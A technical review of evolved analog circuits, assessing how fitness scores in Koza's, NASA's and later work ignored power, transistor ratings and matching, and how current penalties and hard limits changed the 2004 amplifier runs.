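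A misprinted unit could explain the inconsistency. If the sweep ran from −10 to +10 microvolts, the output would move by only 1.3 volts, which fits between ordinary supplies even when it starts from 7.44 volts. The group may instead have carried the description over from the 60 dB problem, where a 20-millivolt sweep produces a reasonable output range of 20 volts. The published numbers don't show whether either explanation is right, so the inconsistency remains unresolved and is poor evidence that evolution exploited a fault in the simulator.

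The score calculation doesn't depend on the answer, because the gain shortfall is the same whatever the width of the sweep.

### Requirements the group knew were missing

In 1997, Koza and colleagues listed requirements that their fitness measure omitted, including power consumption. Critics who point out that nothing in the score limited power are therefore repeating what the group had already disclosed. Koza later acknowledged that leaving circuits with enormous currents in the population had been intentional.

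The disclosure makes it hard to accuse the group of carelessness, but it doesn't make the amplifier more practical. It also fits poorly with the earlier description of a fitness measure for an op amp's major operating characteristics. Those include gain, offset and linearity, but anyone choosing an amplifier to use would also count power. The group's results support a narrower claim, that evolution can find a topology and component values that produce very high gain in simulation. This was a considerable achievement for a method that started without any amplifier design.

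The omitted requirements also interact with the scored ones. Extra current can raise the gain into a low-resistance load, as in the common-source example, so reducing the 96 dB amplifier's power to an acceptable level might also lower its gain.

### NASA's 85 dB amplifier

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center evolved an amplifier whose excess power is easier to trace. In *A Parallel Genetic Algorithm for Automated Electronic Circuit Design*, Lohn, Colombano and colleagues replaced Koza's program trees with a simple list of instructions. Each instruction places one component, or a transistor in a set configuration, and determines where the next instruction starts. For example, one type connects a part between the current point and ground, while another connects a part between the current point and a new point, where the next instruction starts. Almost any list produces a valid circuit,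 though the method can't produce every possible topology.

The group ran the amplifier search ten times. Each run simulated 1,200 candidates per generation for 5,000 generations, or 6 million simulations. The best circuit appeared in generation 3,635. It had a gain of 85.41 dB, or 18,642, and a bandwidth of about 283,000 Hz. Its output offset was 5.44 volts, and it dissipated 8.17 watts.

The offset explains nearly all of that power. The load was 10 ohms, so the 5.44-volt offset drives 0.544 amperes through it, and supplying that current from the circuit's 15-volt source takes 8.16 watts. About 3 watts heat the load, and roughly 5.1 watts heat transistor Q7, which connects the supply to the output. When Lohn and colleagues tested the amplifier with a 1-microvolt signal, the output varied by about 19 millivolts on either side of the offset.

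The paper doesn't name the type of transistor, but it gives Q7's base current as 13 milliamperes. A default SPICE transistor, with a constant β of 100, would need only 5.4 milliamperes. Fairchild Semiconductor's catalogue model of the 2N3904, described in the previous section, predicts about 12.9 milliamperes at the same collector current and voltage, so the NASA group probably used a 2N3904 model. If so, Q7 carried more than two and a half times the real part's rated current and dissipated about eight times its rated power. The catalogue model includes a finite Early voltage and a loss of current gain at high currents, but neither kept Q7 within these ratings.

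Lohn and colleagues name gain, linearity, offset and power dissipation as objectives for the amplifier, but they list only the first three when they describe the error value that the search minimised. They may have included power in a way the paper doesn't describe, or measured it only afterwards.

Even a power term might not have mattered much, depending on how the program measured gain. The target gain was 100,000, and the circuit fell short by about 81,358 as a plain ratio. Adding 8.17 for its power in watts, without a large weight, would have had practically no effect on the ranking. In decibels the shortfall was only 14.6, so the same penalty would have been more than half as large. The paper doesn't specify which scale the program used. The high final offset fits the plain ratio better, since an offset of 5.44 would have been a substantial part of a score in decibels, but a search can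 also fail to reduce a large penalty.

The paper concludes that detailed simulations suggest all its evolved designs are electrically well behaved and therefore suitable for physical implementation. That conclusion is too strong for this amplifier. A builder could replace Q7 with a power transistor on a heat sink, which could comfortably handle half an ampere and 5 watts. But the new transistor would have different electrical parameters, so the builder would have to simulate the circuit again to check the gain and offset. Lohn and colleagues do acknowledge that engineers judge practical amplifiers by a dozen or so specifications, and that matching an engineer's design would require a fitness function that accounts for them all.

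### The 9.34-watt amplifier and the effect of feedback

High power also appears in later work. The 63 dB amplifier from the previous section came from a form of differential evolution adapted to circuits with varying numbers of components. Differential evolution is a search method that creates new candidates by adding scaled differences between existing ones. This description matches *Evolutionary design of operational amplifier using variable-length differential evolution algorithm* (Yuan and He, 2010).

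Campilho-Gomes and colleagues report that the amplifier had a gain of 63.16 dB, or about 1,440, an output offset of 5.04 volts, a power dissipation of 9.34 watts and a bandwidth of 458,800 Hz. It had much less gain than the NASA amplifier but used more power. Its offset, which was similar to the NASA amplifier's, may help explain the power use. If Yuan and He also used a 15-volt supply and a 10-ohm load, the resting output would account for about 7.6 of the 9.34 watts. This is conjecture, and a different supply or load would change that share.

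Campilho-Gomes and colleagues also object that the researchers obtained these figures with a two-resistor feedback network around the amplifier, which makes the response more linear and increases the bandwidth. The results therefore describe the amplifier and the network together, and how the amplifier behaves alone remains unclear.

The same caution applies to the 60 dB amplifier, though much less to the other two. In an ideal inverting amplifier with a source resistor and a feedback resistor, the ratio of the two resistances sets the gain. NASA's test fixture had a 1-megohm feedback resistor and a 10-ohm source resistor, which gives a ceiling of 100,000. The actual gain approaches the ceiling as the feedback becomes stronger:

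gain = ceiling × T / (1 + T)

T is the loop gain, the amplification that a signal receives on one complete trip through the amplifier and back through the feedback network. Feedback reduces distortion by a factor of roughly 1 + T, which one can calculate from the published gain:

1 + T = 1 / (1 − gain/ceiling)

The table below applies this to steady signals, on the assumption that the feedback resistors in Koza's fixtures capped the gain at the target, as they did in NASA's.

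| Amplifier | Gain | Ceiling | Reduction factor, 1 + T | Output offset | Equivalent input offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koza and colleagues, 60 dB | almost 1,000 | 1,000 | more than 6,000 | 0.2 V | 0.20 mV |
| Koza and colleagues, 96 dB | 64,860 | 1,000,000 | 1.07 | 7.44 V | 0.11 mV |
| Lohn and colleagues, 85 dB | 18,642 | 100,000 | 1.23 | 5.44 V | 0.29 mV |

The 60 dB amplifier had a very large reserve of gain, which feedback through the fixture used to reduce distortion. Feedback corrected almost nothing in the two higher-gain circuits. The 60 dB amplifier's reduction would have been smaller at 1,000 Hz, where its gain had already fallen to 59.7 dB, but feedback probably still explains much of the difference between its 0.17 per cent distortion and the 96 dB amplifier's 7.07 per cent.

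The 96 dB amplifier's output sits much further from zero than the other two outputs, mainly because its high gain amplifies a small input error. Dividing each amplifier's output offset by its gain gives similar input offsets for all three, and the 96 dB circuit has the smallest.

Strong feedback also makes it harder to judge a circuit from its output. It can hold the gain at almost exactly 1,000 even if the transistors are poorly biased or very sensitive to temperature, as long as the circuit has enough gain in reserve. The 60 dB amplifier's accurate, low-distortion output therefore does not show whether the currents in its transistors are sensible.

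## Do evolved cube-root and other computational circuits depend on ideal transistors?

An amplifier needs a straight-line response, and strong feedback can produce one even from poorly biased transistors. A computational circuit must produce a particular curve, such as a square or a cube root, and that curve usually comes from the transistors themselves. Engineers use these circuits where digital arithmetic would be too slow, or where converting a signal to digital form and back isn't worthwhile for a single function.

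Streeter, Keane and Koza write in *Iterative Refinement of Computational Circuits using Genetic Programming* that computational circuits are extremely difficult to design, even for ordinary functions, and that success usually comes from exploiting a component property that suits the function. An evolved circuit that relies on transistor physics is therefore similar to most successful designs, but it becomes impractical when it relies on a property that only simulated transistors have.

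### Taking a root with four transistors

Human designers often start from the exponential law of the bipolar transistor. Rearranged, the law makes the base–emitter voltage depend on the logarithm of the current:

V = VT · ln(I/IS)

Adding such voltages adds logarithms, which amounts to multiplying currents. A standard square-root circuit does this with four matched transistors. One carries the input current and another carries a fixed reference current, and their base–emitter voltages add up. The other two both carry the output current, and their voltages also add up. The wiring forces the two sums to be equal:

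VT · ln(Iin/IS) + VT · ln(Iref/IS) = 2 · VT · ln(Iout/IS)

VT and IS cancel, which leaves Iout = √(Iin · Iref). With a reference of 100 microamperes, an input of 25 microamperes gives an output of 50. A cube root needs three junctions on each side. All three on one side carry the output current, while on the other side one carries the input and two carry the reference. With the same 100-microampere reference, an input of 12.5 microamperes gives an output of 50.

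The cancellation makes the circuit almost independent of temperature, although VT rises from 25.9 millivolts at 27 °C to 30.9 millivolts at 85 °C and IS rises far more steeply. But the terms cancel only if all the transistors are identical and at the same temperature. If the transistor carrying the input current has an IS 10 per cent higher than the others, the output falls by about 5 per cent. If it is one degree warmer, the 2-millivolt drop in its base–emitter voltage lowers the output by about 4 per cent. Designers reduce these errors by placing the transistors side by side on one chip.

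An ordinary SPICE simulation has no such errors, because all transistors of one type share the same parameters and temperature. It also leaves out the effect of power on accuracy. At the 2N3904's rated thermal resistance of 200 °C per watt, an extra 10 milliwatts in the input transistor would warm it by 2 °C and lower the output by about 7 per cent.

A circuit can also produce the right curve without cancellation. Suppose two matched transistors have base–emitter voltages that differ by a fixed 100 millivolts. One then carries 48 times the current of the other at 27 °C, but only 26 times at 85 °C. If evolution has tuned the resistors to a ratio of 48, the circuit will be accurate only near 27 °C. A test at that temperature can't distinguish it from a circuit with proper cancellation.

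### The 1997 cube-root circuit

Koza's group evolved a cube-root circuit in 1997, using the same catalogue transistor models it used for its amplifiers. The best circuit appeared in generation 60 and had 36 transistors, two diodes and 12 resistors.

The 1999 chapter by Koza and colleagues gives these figures for a square-root circuit, but that label is probably a mistake. The test inputs run from −250 to +250 millivolts, and a negative number has no real square root. Two later papers that repeated the problem, Sapargaliyev and Kalganova's *Unconstrained evolution of analogue computational "QR" circuit with oscillating length representation* and Slezák and Petržela's *Evolutionary Synthesis of Cube Root Computational Circuit* (2014), give the same score for the cube-root circuit.

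The program tested the circuit at 21 equally spaced steady input voltages and added up the output errors, multiplying an error by ten if the output was more than 1 per cent from its target. A circuit that always gives zero volts would score about 99. The evolved circuit scored 1.68, which corresponds to an average error of 8 to 12 millivolts without the tenfold penalties, or around 2 per cent of the target voltage's average size of 472 millivolts.

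The test leaves the circuit's behaviour between its 21 points largely unchecked. The cube root is steepest around zero, and its target rises from 0 to 292 millivolts between the inputs of 0 and 25 millivolts, so nearly half of the positive output range lies between two neighbouring test points. Streeter and colleagues encountered a similar problem when they evolved formulas to approximate a sine curve. Their last formula fitted the 100 test points better than the previous one, but it had a large spike between two of them, and its true average error was about 350 times worse.

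The cube-root test also kept the temperature and supply voltages fixed and used perfectly matched transistors. If the output was proportional to VT, warming the circuit by 6 °C would change it by 2 per cent, as much as the circuit's average error. The published results don't show whether the output depended on VT this way. Sapargaliyev and Kalganova judged from the structure of their own circuit and Koza's that both would need a second round of evolution to withstand changes in temperature, supply voltage and noise, but they reported no temperature test.

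The score also did not include supply current or power. For the high-gain amplifiers, the large resting output at least gives a minimum for the power. The cube-root circuit's output gives no useful minimum, because it should never exceed 0.63 volts, which takes only 0.63 milliamperes and 0.4 milliwatts in a 1-kilohm load. Any excessive current would flow inside the circuit, where the score did not measure it.

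### Two circuits tested at several temperatures

Koza's group did vary the temperature when the problem required it. Its 1997 paper on eight analog circuits included a temperature sensor, whose output voltage should follow the temperature, and a voltage reference, whose output should stay constant when the temperature or supply voltage changes.

Human designers can build both a thermometer and a voltage reference from one effect. If one transistor carries eight times the current of an identical one, their base–emitter voltages differ by VT · ln 8, which is 53.8 millivolts at 27 °C and 64.2 millivolts at 85 °C. This difference is proportional to absolute temperature, so it can serve as a thermometer. For a voltage reference, the designer amplifies the difference about 11 times and adds it to an ordinary base–emitter voltage. The amplified difference rises by about 2 millivolts per degree and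 the base–emitter voltage falls by about the same amount, so their sum stays nearly constant.

The evolved sensor was within tolerance at 16 of 21 test points, and the reference at 90 of 105. These results are less complete than the cube-root circuit's accurate curve, but they are better evidence of a usable design. A reference that depended on one exact value of VT would have failed at most temperatures, and the search would have ranked it poorly. The scores show that Koza's method could account for operating conditions as well as a target curve, though this required more simulations per candidate.

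Even in these tests, all the transistors warmed together and stayed perfectly matched. The tests also left out power use and the self-heating it causes. This omission matters especially for a temperature sensor, because a real one that uses too much power partly measures its own temperature.

A circuit evolved on real hardware can still come to depend on a constant temperature if the test never varies it. Sapargaliyev (2011), in *Automatic Design of Analogue Circuits*, recounts an experiment by Thompson, who evolved a circuit on a programmable chip to distinguish between two tones. Although the search measured real transistors instead of using a device model, the circuit was not robust to changes in temperature or components. Thompson later evolved a version that was.

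### Later circuits and a patented cube generator

Streeter and colleagues made evolved computational circuits more accurate by evolving, in a second run, another circuit that approximated the first one's error, then adding the two outputs. This cut the average error from 46.8 to 5.6 millivolts for squaring and from 11.8 to 3.4 millivolts for the square root, but only from 22.3 to 17.1 millivolts for cubing. Instead of steady inputs, the tests used a ramp from 0 to 1 volt over one second and a ramp back down over 100 seconds. The transistor models were again the 2N3904 and 2N3906, and the score still measured only output error.

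In *Use Of Genetic Programming For Automatic Synthesis* (Streeter, Keane and Koza, 2003), the group also reported re-creating the functions of five analog circuits patented since January 2000. One was a low-voltage circuit by Cipriani and Takeshian whose output current is approximately the cube of its input current. The evolved version's average error over four tests was 59 per cent of the patented circuit's. In a separate experiment, the group kept the patented circuit and evolved a correction for it, which reduced the average error from 7.13 to 0.99 millivolts. The corrected circuit also did better on inputs that the search hadn't used. A second correction lowered the measured error slightly more, but the output had sharp spikes and was generally no better on new inputs.

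For this problem the experimenters limited the circuits' supply to 2 volts, so every candidate met the patent's low-voltage requirement without any penalty in the score. But the low voltage didn't limit the current.

The corrected circuit also has an ideal part outside its transistors. The test fixture includes a voltage-addition block that adds the correction to the patented circuit's output, so evolution didn't have to design one. A real adder would use power and introduce errors. For example, the µA741's typical input offset of 1 millivolt is as large as the corrected circuit's average error.

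Sapargaliyev and Kalganova's first cube-root circuit had 24 transistors, 12 resistors and two diodes, and scored 2.27. Evolving it took about 4 million simulations, compared with about 38 million for Koza's. They described the work as a demonstration of evolutionary search, not meant for real-world applications. Their 2010 paper, *Challenging the evolutionary strategy for synthesis of analogue computational circuits*, then extended the method to squaring, cubing and square roots. In the thesis, the best new cube-root circuit has 39 components and scores 0.25, an improvement on Koza's 1.68.

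The thesis's comparison for cubing is less convincing. It gives an average error of 0.29 millivolts for the evolved circuit and 7.13 millivolts for the patented one, a 25-fold difference. But the evolved circuit's target output never exceeds 15.6 millivolts, while Streeter and colleagues tested the patented circuit up to 2 volts. The 0.29 millivolts also includes the tenfold penalties. Without them, the evolved circuit's error is between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent relative to its average target, compared with about 1.4 per cent for the patented circuit. The patented circuit has 12 components, and the evolved one has 44. The evolved circuit's small output could also make it more sensitive to temperature, since a one-degree difference between two transistors shifts a base–emitter voltage by about an eighth of that full output.

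### Did anyone check these circuits with other models?

None of these publications reports building a computational circuit or testing one with a deliberately different transistor model. Sapargaliyev came closest, comparing several published circuits by simulating them in PSPICE, a commercial version of SPICE. Some of Koza's circuits scored exactly as published, which Sapargaliyev took as confirmation that PSPICE's "default models" were the right ones. Because the comparison was meant to reproduce the original conditions, it couldn't show how the circuits respond to different transistors.

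Other circuits didn't reproduce so well. PSPICE found no solution for Koza's squaring circuit. A square-root circuit that Mydlowec and Koza evolved in 2000 scored 70.4, not far from the 97.5 that a circuit with no output would get. The thesis also lists an average error of 20 millivolts for it, which could give a score of at most 4.2, so the two figures must come from different tests. The transistor model might explain the discrepancy, but so might a different load, a different input range or a mistake in copying the circuit.

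| Circuits | Transistor model | Test | Current or power reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koza and colleagues, cube root | 2N3904 and 2N3906 | 21 steady inputs | None |
| Streeter and colleagues, squaring, square root and cubing | 2N3904 and 2N3906 | Two ramps, supplies of ±15 V | None |
| Streeter and colleagues, corrected patent circuit | 2N3904 and 2N3906 | Two ramps, 2 V supply | None |
| Sapargaliyev, four functions | PSPICE "default models" | 21 points on a ramp, supplies of ±15 V | None |
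| Slezák and Petržela, cube root | ngspice defaults | 21 steady inputs, supplies of ±10 V | None |

### A cube-root circuit that needs ideal junctions

Slezák and Petržela's circuit can be examined more closely because they printed its complete netlist. Their search method learns which connections are common in good circuits, and its best result scored 1.44 with only 14 working transistors. The netlist defines an NPN and a PNP transistor without setting any parameters, so both have SPICE's default values, including an infinite Early voltage and no series resistance.

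The simulated circuit probably uses little power, some tens of milliwatts by a rough hand calculation. The only significant current from the +10-volt supply flows through a 4.7-kilohm resistor, which can pass at most 4.3 milliamperes. Two transistors connect directly to the −10-volt supply, but the rest of the circuit can deliver only a few milliamperes to each.

Those two transistors do depend on matching. They share a base connection and an emitter connection, so in the simulation they carry exactly equal currents. One of them draws its current directly from the output. In a real pair, a 10 per cent difference in IS would make the currents differ by 10 per cent and could noticeably distort the cube root.

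A more serious problem is that a path between the two supplies contains no resistor. It runs from +10 volts through the reverse-biased emitter junctions of two other transistors, then through the forward-biased base–emitter junctions of the matched pair to −10 volts. The forward-biased junctions drop less than a volt, which leaves about 19 volts across the two reversed junctions. The 2N3904's limit is 6 volts for one such junction, so at least one would exceed it however the voltage divides.

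In ngspice, the reversed junctions never break down, and almost no current flows along this path. In a circuit built from ordinary small transistors, these junctions would probably break down and let a large current flow between the supplies. A builder could remove the two transistors, which do almost nothing in the simulation. But a third transistor, whose base is connected to the input, also has a reverse voltage of about 9 volts across its emitter junction.

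This circuit therefore depends on an ideal transistor, though this can't be seen from its accurate output or its simulated supply current. A penalty on supply current wouldn't have removed it from the search, because the dangerous current appears only when the junctions can break down.

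## What happened when limits on current were added to the score?

A penalty on supply current should help more with amplifiers than with that cube-root circuit, because the simulator does predict the current that an overpowered amplifier draws. Koza's group tried this in 2004, when it set out to evolve amplifiers that could meet a commercial data sheet. In *Toward Automated Design of Industrial-Strength Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza, Jones and colleagues write that none of their previous runs had removed badly flawed circuits, such as those "drawing enormous amounts of current" or those with no connection to the input, the output or the power supplies.

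### The "clean hands" defence

The group had left these circuits in on purpose. In what it called a "clean hands" approach, the experimenters supplied as little knowledge of electronics as possible to show what genetic programming could do alone. When re-creating patented circuits, they had even withheld reusable subprograms from problems with obvious repetition. But the group conceded that this approach is "entirely irrelevant to a practicing engineer" who wants to design real circuits.

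The defence is reasonable for design hints, because if the experimenters supply a good input stage, a reader can't easily tell how much of the amplifier evolution invented. It is weaker for a limit on supply current, which is a user requirement and gives the search no information about how to meet it. Koza's method always let the user state requirements through the fitness function, so including a current limit there would not have added any design help. Removing high-current circuits early in a run is closer to a hint, since the group expected it to save computing time and leave more useful variety in the population.

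The omission also weakens the evidence from the group's earlier successes. All 11 of its full runs on six recently patented circuits had produced satisfactory designs, which the group took as a sign that its techniques were nowhere near their limits. But the group also acknowledged that published scores for evolved circuits rarely had as many as four elements, while a commercial data sheet has a dozen or more. The runs must have succeeded partly because the scores required so little.

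### A stricter test

The group used the LM124, a commercial op amp with a gain of 100 dB, as its model, but published results for a 40 dB amplifier. That is a 100-fold gain, far below the 64,860-fold gain of the group's 1996 circuit.

The program now penalised unconnected circuits severely. It also measured the current through the positive and negative supplies and removed circuits that drew too much. The group narrowed the range of resistor and capacitor values from about ten orders of magnitude to about three, mainly because extreme values take up too much area on a chip. New functions could insert several useful two-transistor combinations in one step.

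Every candidate also started with the same input stage, a differential pair. In its basic form, this is two matched transistors that share a steady current. When one input rises above the other, more of the current flows through one side, so the output depends on the difference between the inputs. If both transistors warm up equally, the two sides change together and the effects largely cancel. The group's version had four transistors and three connection points, to which evolution added the rest of the amplifier. The earlier searches did not start with a balanced first stage and had to evolve one.

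The program then tested each candidate in five fixtures:

- The first measured gain without feedback at the signal frequency, along with bandwidth and stability.
- The second repeated these measurements with the inputs exchanged, which should turn the output upside down.
- The third measured input bias current. It used 1-megohm resistors, across which a current of 80 nanoamperes produces an easily measured 80 millivolts.
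- The fourth measured offset by connecting the output directly back to an input.
- The fifth applied two different signals and checked the output's size and shape, including under different loads.

Supply current needed no fixture of its own, because SPICE calculates it in every simulation. Altogether the score had 16 elements, which the group sorted into four kinds:

| Kind of requirement | Elements | Treatment in the score |
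|---|---|---|
| Most important | At least 10 dB of gain | Large reward for reaching it |
| Behaving like an amplifier | Bandwidth and stability, each measured both ways round; inversion when the inputs are exchanged | No penalty once met |
| Meeting a single value | Gain measured both ways round, output swing, offset, input bias current, performance under different loads, supply current | No penalty once met |
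| Matching a signal | Shape of the output, size of the output, shape at large swings | Remaining error continues to count |

### Why a plain wire scores well

The group gave the 10 dB requirement special treatment because equal weights can favor a circuit that doesn't amplify. Suppose a score counts gain, offset and distortion equally, with a penalty between 0 and 1 for each. A wire from input to output has no gain, so it gets the full gain penalty of 1, but it adds no offset or distortion, so its total is also 1. A crude amplifier that reaches a quarter of the target gain might get 0.75 for gain and 0.5 for each of the others, a total of 1.75. The search would select the wire over the amplifier, and almost any single change to the wire would make its score worse.

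Adding supply current to such a score improves the wire's score even further, since a wire draws none. A search for low-power amplifiers therefore has to require amplification first. Requiring a gain of 10 dB, a factor of about 3.2, is enough to exclude wires, though a single poorly used transistor can provide that much.

The test of output shape also helps. It uses a direction cosine, which compares the output g with the difference d between the two inputs:

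direction cosine = ∫ d·g dt / (size of d × size of g)

The size of a signal here is the square root of the integral of its square. The result is 1 if the two signals have the same shape, whatever their sizes, and 0 if they are unrelated. The two test signals have equal strength and frequencies of 5 Hz and 3 Hz. A wire that passes on only the first signal would therefore get about 0.71, while a perfect differential amplifier would get 1.

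For the other elements, the group estimated the worst value likely to occur and scaled each penalty to reach 30,000 at that value. It treated most of them as constraints, so the penalty fell to zero once a circuit met the requirement, and further improvement didn't affect the score. An amplifier that already draws little enough current can't raise its rank by drawing even less, so the search can concentrate on its remaining faults, and the experimenters don't have to decide how much gain to trade for each milliampere saved. But when a circuit still breaks a limit, the constraint acts as an ordinary penalty that improvements elsewhere can offset.

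### Two runs, each with one failure

The first run found circuits with at least 10 dB of gain and amplifier-like behaviour by generation 1. In generation 17 it reached a core layout that lasted to the end, made up of the differential pair, transistor Q5, resistor R1, the positive supply and the output. Later generations added parts around this core. Three of these additions each brought one measure within its limit: performance under different loads between generations 30 and 73, input bias current in generation 104, and offset in generation 113.

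The run ended at generation 120 with a circuit that met every minimum requirement except the one for supply current. It drew 30 milliamperes. If that current flows from the +15-volt supply to the −15-volt supply, the amplifier uses 0.9 watts. Koza and colleagues explained that the penalty for supply current was less than the sum of all the errors, which is how a circuit with excessive current could win. The circuit had also survived the removal of high-current candidates, so the removal threshold must have been more lenient than the requirement.

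For the second run, the group rescaled the supply-current penalty to what it called an arguably more realistic worst case. The best circuit then met the supply-current requirement, but its input bias current was 112 nanoamperes, above the limit of 80.

The heavier penalty on one current may have moved the failure to the other, but evolutionary runs are random and there was only one with each scaling, so the second might have ended differently even with the old penalty. The requirements do conflict, however. Koza, Jones and colleagues noted in *Toward Industrial-Strength Automated Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* (2004), a set of conference slides on the same project, that offset, supply current and input bias current all become harder to control as gain increases. Limiting input bias current limits the input transistor's collector current, which reduces its amplification.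 If β is 100 and the base may draw no more than 80 nanoamperes, the collector can carry only 8 microamperes.

Both results are much closer to a usable amplifier than the circuits of the 1990s were, but neither run met the full specification, even at 40 dB.

### Where the 30 milliamperes probably went

R1 may account for almost all of the first run's 30-milliampere supply current. Its published value is 521 ohms, so if it connects the +15-volt supply to the output, and the output rests near zero volts, it carries 15/521 amperes, or 28.8 milliamperes. R1 would then give off about 0.43 watts of heat, and Q5 would give off another 0.43 watts if it carried the same current to the negative supply.

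A larger resistor R1 would save power but weaken the output. If the amplifier drives a 1-kilohm load and Q5 is off, R1 and the load divide the 15 volts between them, so the output can rise to 9.9 volts. If R1 were ten times larger, the resting current would fall to 2.9 milliamperes, but the output could rise to only 2.4 volts. The score included output swing and performance under different loads, and a larger R1 would have worsened it on both measures.

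Commercial designers avoid this conflict with a different output stage. In the LM124, a transistor supplies current to the load as needed, so the chip doesn't have to carry that current all the time. Texas Instruments' *LMx24-N, LM2902-N Low-Power, Quad-Operational Amplifiers* (2000) lists a typical output current of 40 milliamperes, although the chip's own supply current is only about 1 milliampere.

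If this explanation is right, the amplifier needed a new output stage, and the search couldn't easily have repaired it by adjusting component values. But the amplifier's core was already in place by generation 17. Replacing that core late in the run would probably have disturbed several requirements the circuit already met, and the penalty for supply current would have had to outweigh that damage.

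### How the results compare with the LM124

The LM124 data sheet gives the total supply current for the chip's four amplifiers. With a 30-volt supply and no loads, this is typically 1.5 milliamperes and at most 3 milliamperes. The table divides those figures by four to get the current per amplifier.

| | First run | Second run | One LM124 amplifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 40 dB target | 40 dB target | 100 dB typical |
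| Supply current | 30 mA | Within the group's limit | 0.375 mA typical, 0.75 mA maximum |
| Power at 30 V | Up to 900 mW | Not reported | 11 mW typical, 23 mW maximum |
| Input bias current | Within the 80 nA limit | 112 nA | 45 nA typical, 150 nA maximum |

The first evolved amplifier draws about 80 times as much current as a typical LM124 amplifier and has a thousandth of its gain. Texas Instruments limits the LM124's ceramic package, which holds four amplifiers, to a total of 1,260 milliwatts of heat. One such evolved amplifier would stay within that limit, but two together could exceed it.

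The second run's failure looks minor by comparison. Its 112 nanoamperes would meet the ordinary LM124's limit of 150 at 25 °C. The group's limit of 80 matches that of the LM224A, a better grade of the same chip. An engineer might well accept 112 nanoamperes, depending on what the amplifier is connected to, but few would accept 0.9 watts for a gain of 100. Comparing the runs therefore requires considering the size and consequences of each failure as well as the number of failures.

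### Ideal current sources

The first run's circuit includes five current sources. In SPICE, a current source is an ideal part that passes exactly the stated current whatever the rest of the circuit does. The five pass 1.37 milliamperes, 951 microamperes, 60.9 microamperes, 49.7 microamperes and 13.7 picoamperes. These add up to about 2.4 milliamperes, so they don't directly account for the 30-milliampere supply current.

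The group probably allowed these parts because simplified drawings of the LM124 also contain current sources, four in each amplifier. On a real chip, each source has to be its own circuit. In its data sheet, Texas Instruments (1975) labels the sources as current regulators with approximate values and counts 95 ordinary transistors on the whole chip. Koza and colleagues count 13 in each amplifier, excluding the current sources, or 52 across the chip's four amplifiers. The simplified circuit omits the other 43, many of which presumably set and regulate its currents.

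Unlike those transistors, an ideal source keeps its current exactly constant when the voltage across it changes. If a real transistor with an Early voltage of 74 volts carried 1.37 milliamperes, a 10-volt change at its collector would change its current by about 0.19 milliamperes, or 14 per cent. An ideal source also works with no voltage across it, and temperature and a falling supply don't affect it. In effect, the search gets perfect biasing without having to evolve a circuit for it.

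The circuit met its requirement for different loads when the search added the 1.37-milliampere current source, and it met its requirement for input bias current when the search added the 951-microampere one. Both results therefore depend partly on components that a builder would still have to design. The replacements would need extra transistors and some extra supply current, and the builder would have to check both requirements again.

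The 13.7-picoampere source is probably a leftover with almost no effect on the amplifier. SPICE normally adds a tiny conductance across each junction as a numerical aid, and that conductance passes the same current at 13.7 volts.

An ideal current source can also add power that a limit on supply current doesn't cover. If a 1.37-milliampere source pushes current from a point at −10 volts to one at +10 volts, it adds about 27 milliwatts to the circuit, and none of this has to come from the supplies. There is no evidence that the 2004 circuit exploited this, but a future search could unless the experimenters count the power from every source or build the current sources out of transistors.

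The group recognised that a real amplifier might have to work from −40 to +105 °C, with its supply 10 per cent too high or too low, and with components that differ from their models. The reported score covered different loads but none of these variations. Testing only the two extremes of each would take eight combinations, and repeating all five fixtures for each combination would require 40 sets of tests per candidate instead of five. Temperature tests would also have been less informative with ideal sources, which keep their currents perfectly steady at every temperature and so would have made the simulated amplifier look more stable than a real one.

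### Weighted penalties and hard limits

The two runs show how difficult it is to choose a weight. Leaving aside the special reward for gain, the part of the score that matters here has this form:

score = E + w × (excess supply current)

E is the total of all the other penalties and errors, and w is the weight on each milliampere above the limit. Suppose circuit A meets the current limit and circuit B doesn't. B still ranks higher if

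w × (B's excess current) < A's other errors − B's other errors

The search therefore accepts an excessive current whenever that current improves the rest of the score enough. To prevent this, w must be greater than the largest improvement that an extra milliampere can produce, which is unknown until the search has found the circuits.

The group's scaling rule sets w from the assumed worst case. The group didn't publish its numbers for supply current, but an invented example shows how much they matter. Suppose the limit is 3 milliamperes and the penalty grows in proportion to the excess. A 30-milliampere circuit gets a penalty of about 810 if the assumed worst case is 1 ampere, and about 8,350 if it is 100 milliamperes. A circuit that met the limit but had other errors 5,000 points worse would beat the 30-milliampere circuit only under the 100-milliampere assumption.

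This also shows a weakness in the rule. Random circuits can draw extremely large currents, so a realistic estimate of the worst case may be very high. The higher that estimate, the smaller the penalty for a current that is too high but well below the worst case.

With a hard limit, a circuit can't make up for excess current by scoring well on other measures. The simplest version rejects every circuit that draws too much current. If nearly all early candidates break the limit, this can leave the search without guidance, because a circuit that draws 4 milliamperes is rejected just like one that draws 4 amperes. A better version ranks every circuit that meets all the limits above every circuit that doesn't, then ranks the failing circuits by how far they miss. The limits have to include a minimum gain, because a wire from input to output would meet any limit on supply current.

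A hard limit would have made the search prefer a circuit that met every requirement as soon as one appeared, even if its output matched the target signals less closely. The weighted score didn't guarantee this. But if no circuit in the population met every requirement, the 30-milliampere design might still have been the best available, so a hard limit wouldn't necessarily have given the 2004 group a finished amplifier.

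Multiplying partial scores, as Campilho-Gomes and colleagues do, is a compromise between the two. Suppose the desired supply current is 0.75 milliamperes and has a weight of 1. Under their formula for quantities that should be small, a circuit that reduced its current from 30 to 0.75 milliamperes would multiply its overall score by about 26. A circuit could in principle make up for the excess current, but it would need a very large improvement elsewhere.

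### Other work that counted power

Other researchers had made power an aim before 2004. Zebulum, Pacheco and Vellasco (1998) treated amplifier design as a problem with several objectives in *A multi-objective optimisation methodology applied to the synthesis of low-power operational amplifiers*. They then worked with Jonathan and others to study such a method for operational transconductance amplifiers, whose output is a current, in *Multiobjective Optimization Techniques* (Jonathan, Pacheco and colleagues, 2000). Koza's group could therefore have included power in the 1990s, as its own explanation also implies.

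Later work separated limits from objectives more clearly. In *Constraint multi-objective automated synthesis for CMOS operational amplifier* (2012), Tao, Fan and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to minimise power and chip area while treating the user's specifications as constraints. Their method needs no weights or penalty settings, and they reported better results than the methods they compared it with. This is encouraging evidence for hard limits, but the algorithm chose only the amplifier's parameters and used polynomial formulas to calculate the amplifier's performance.

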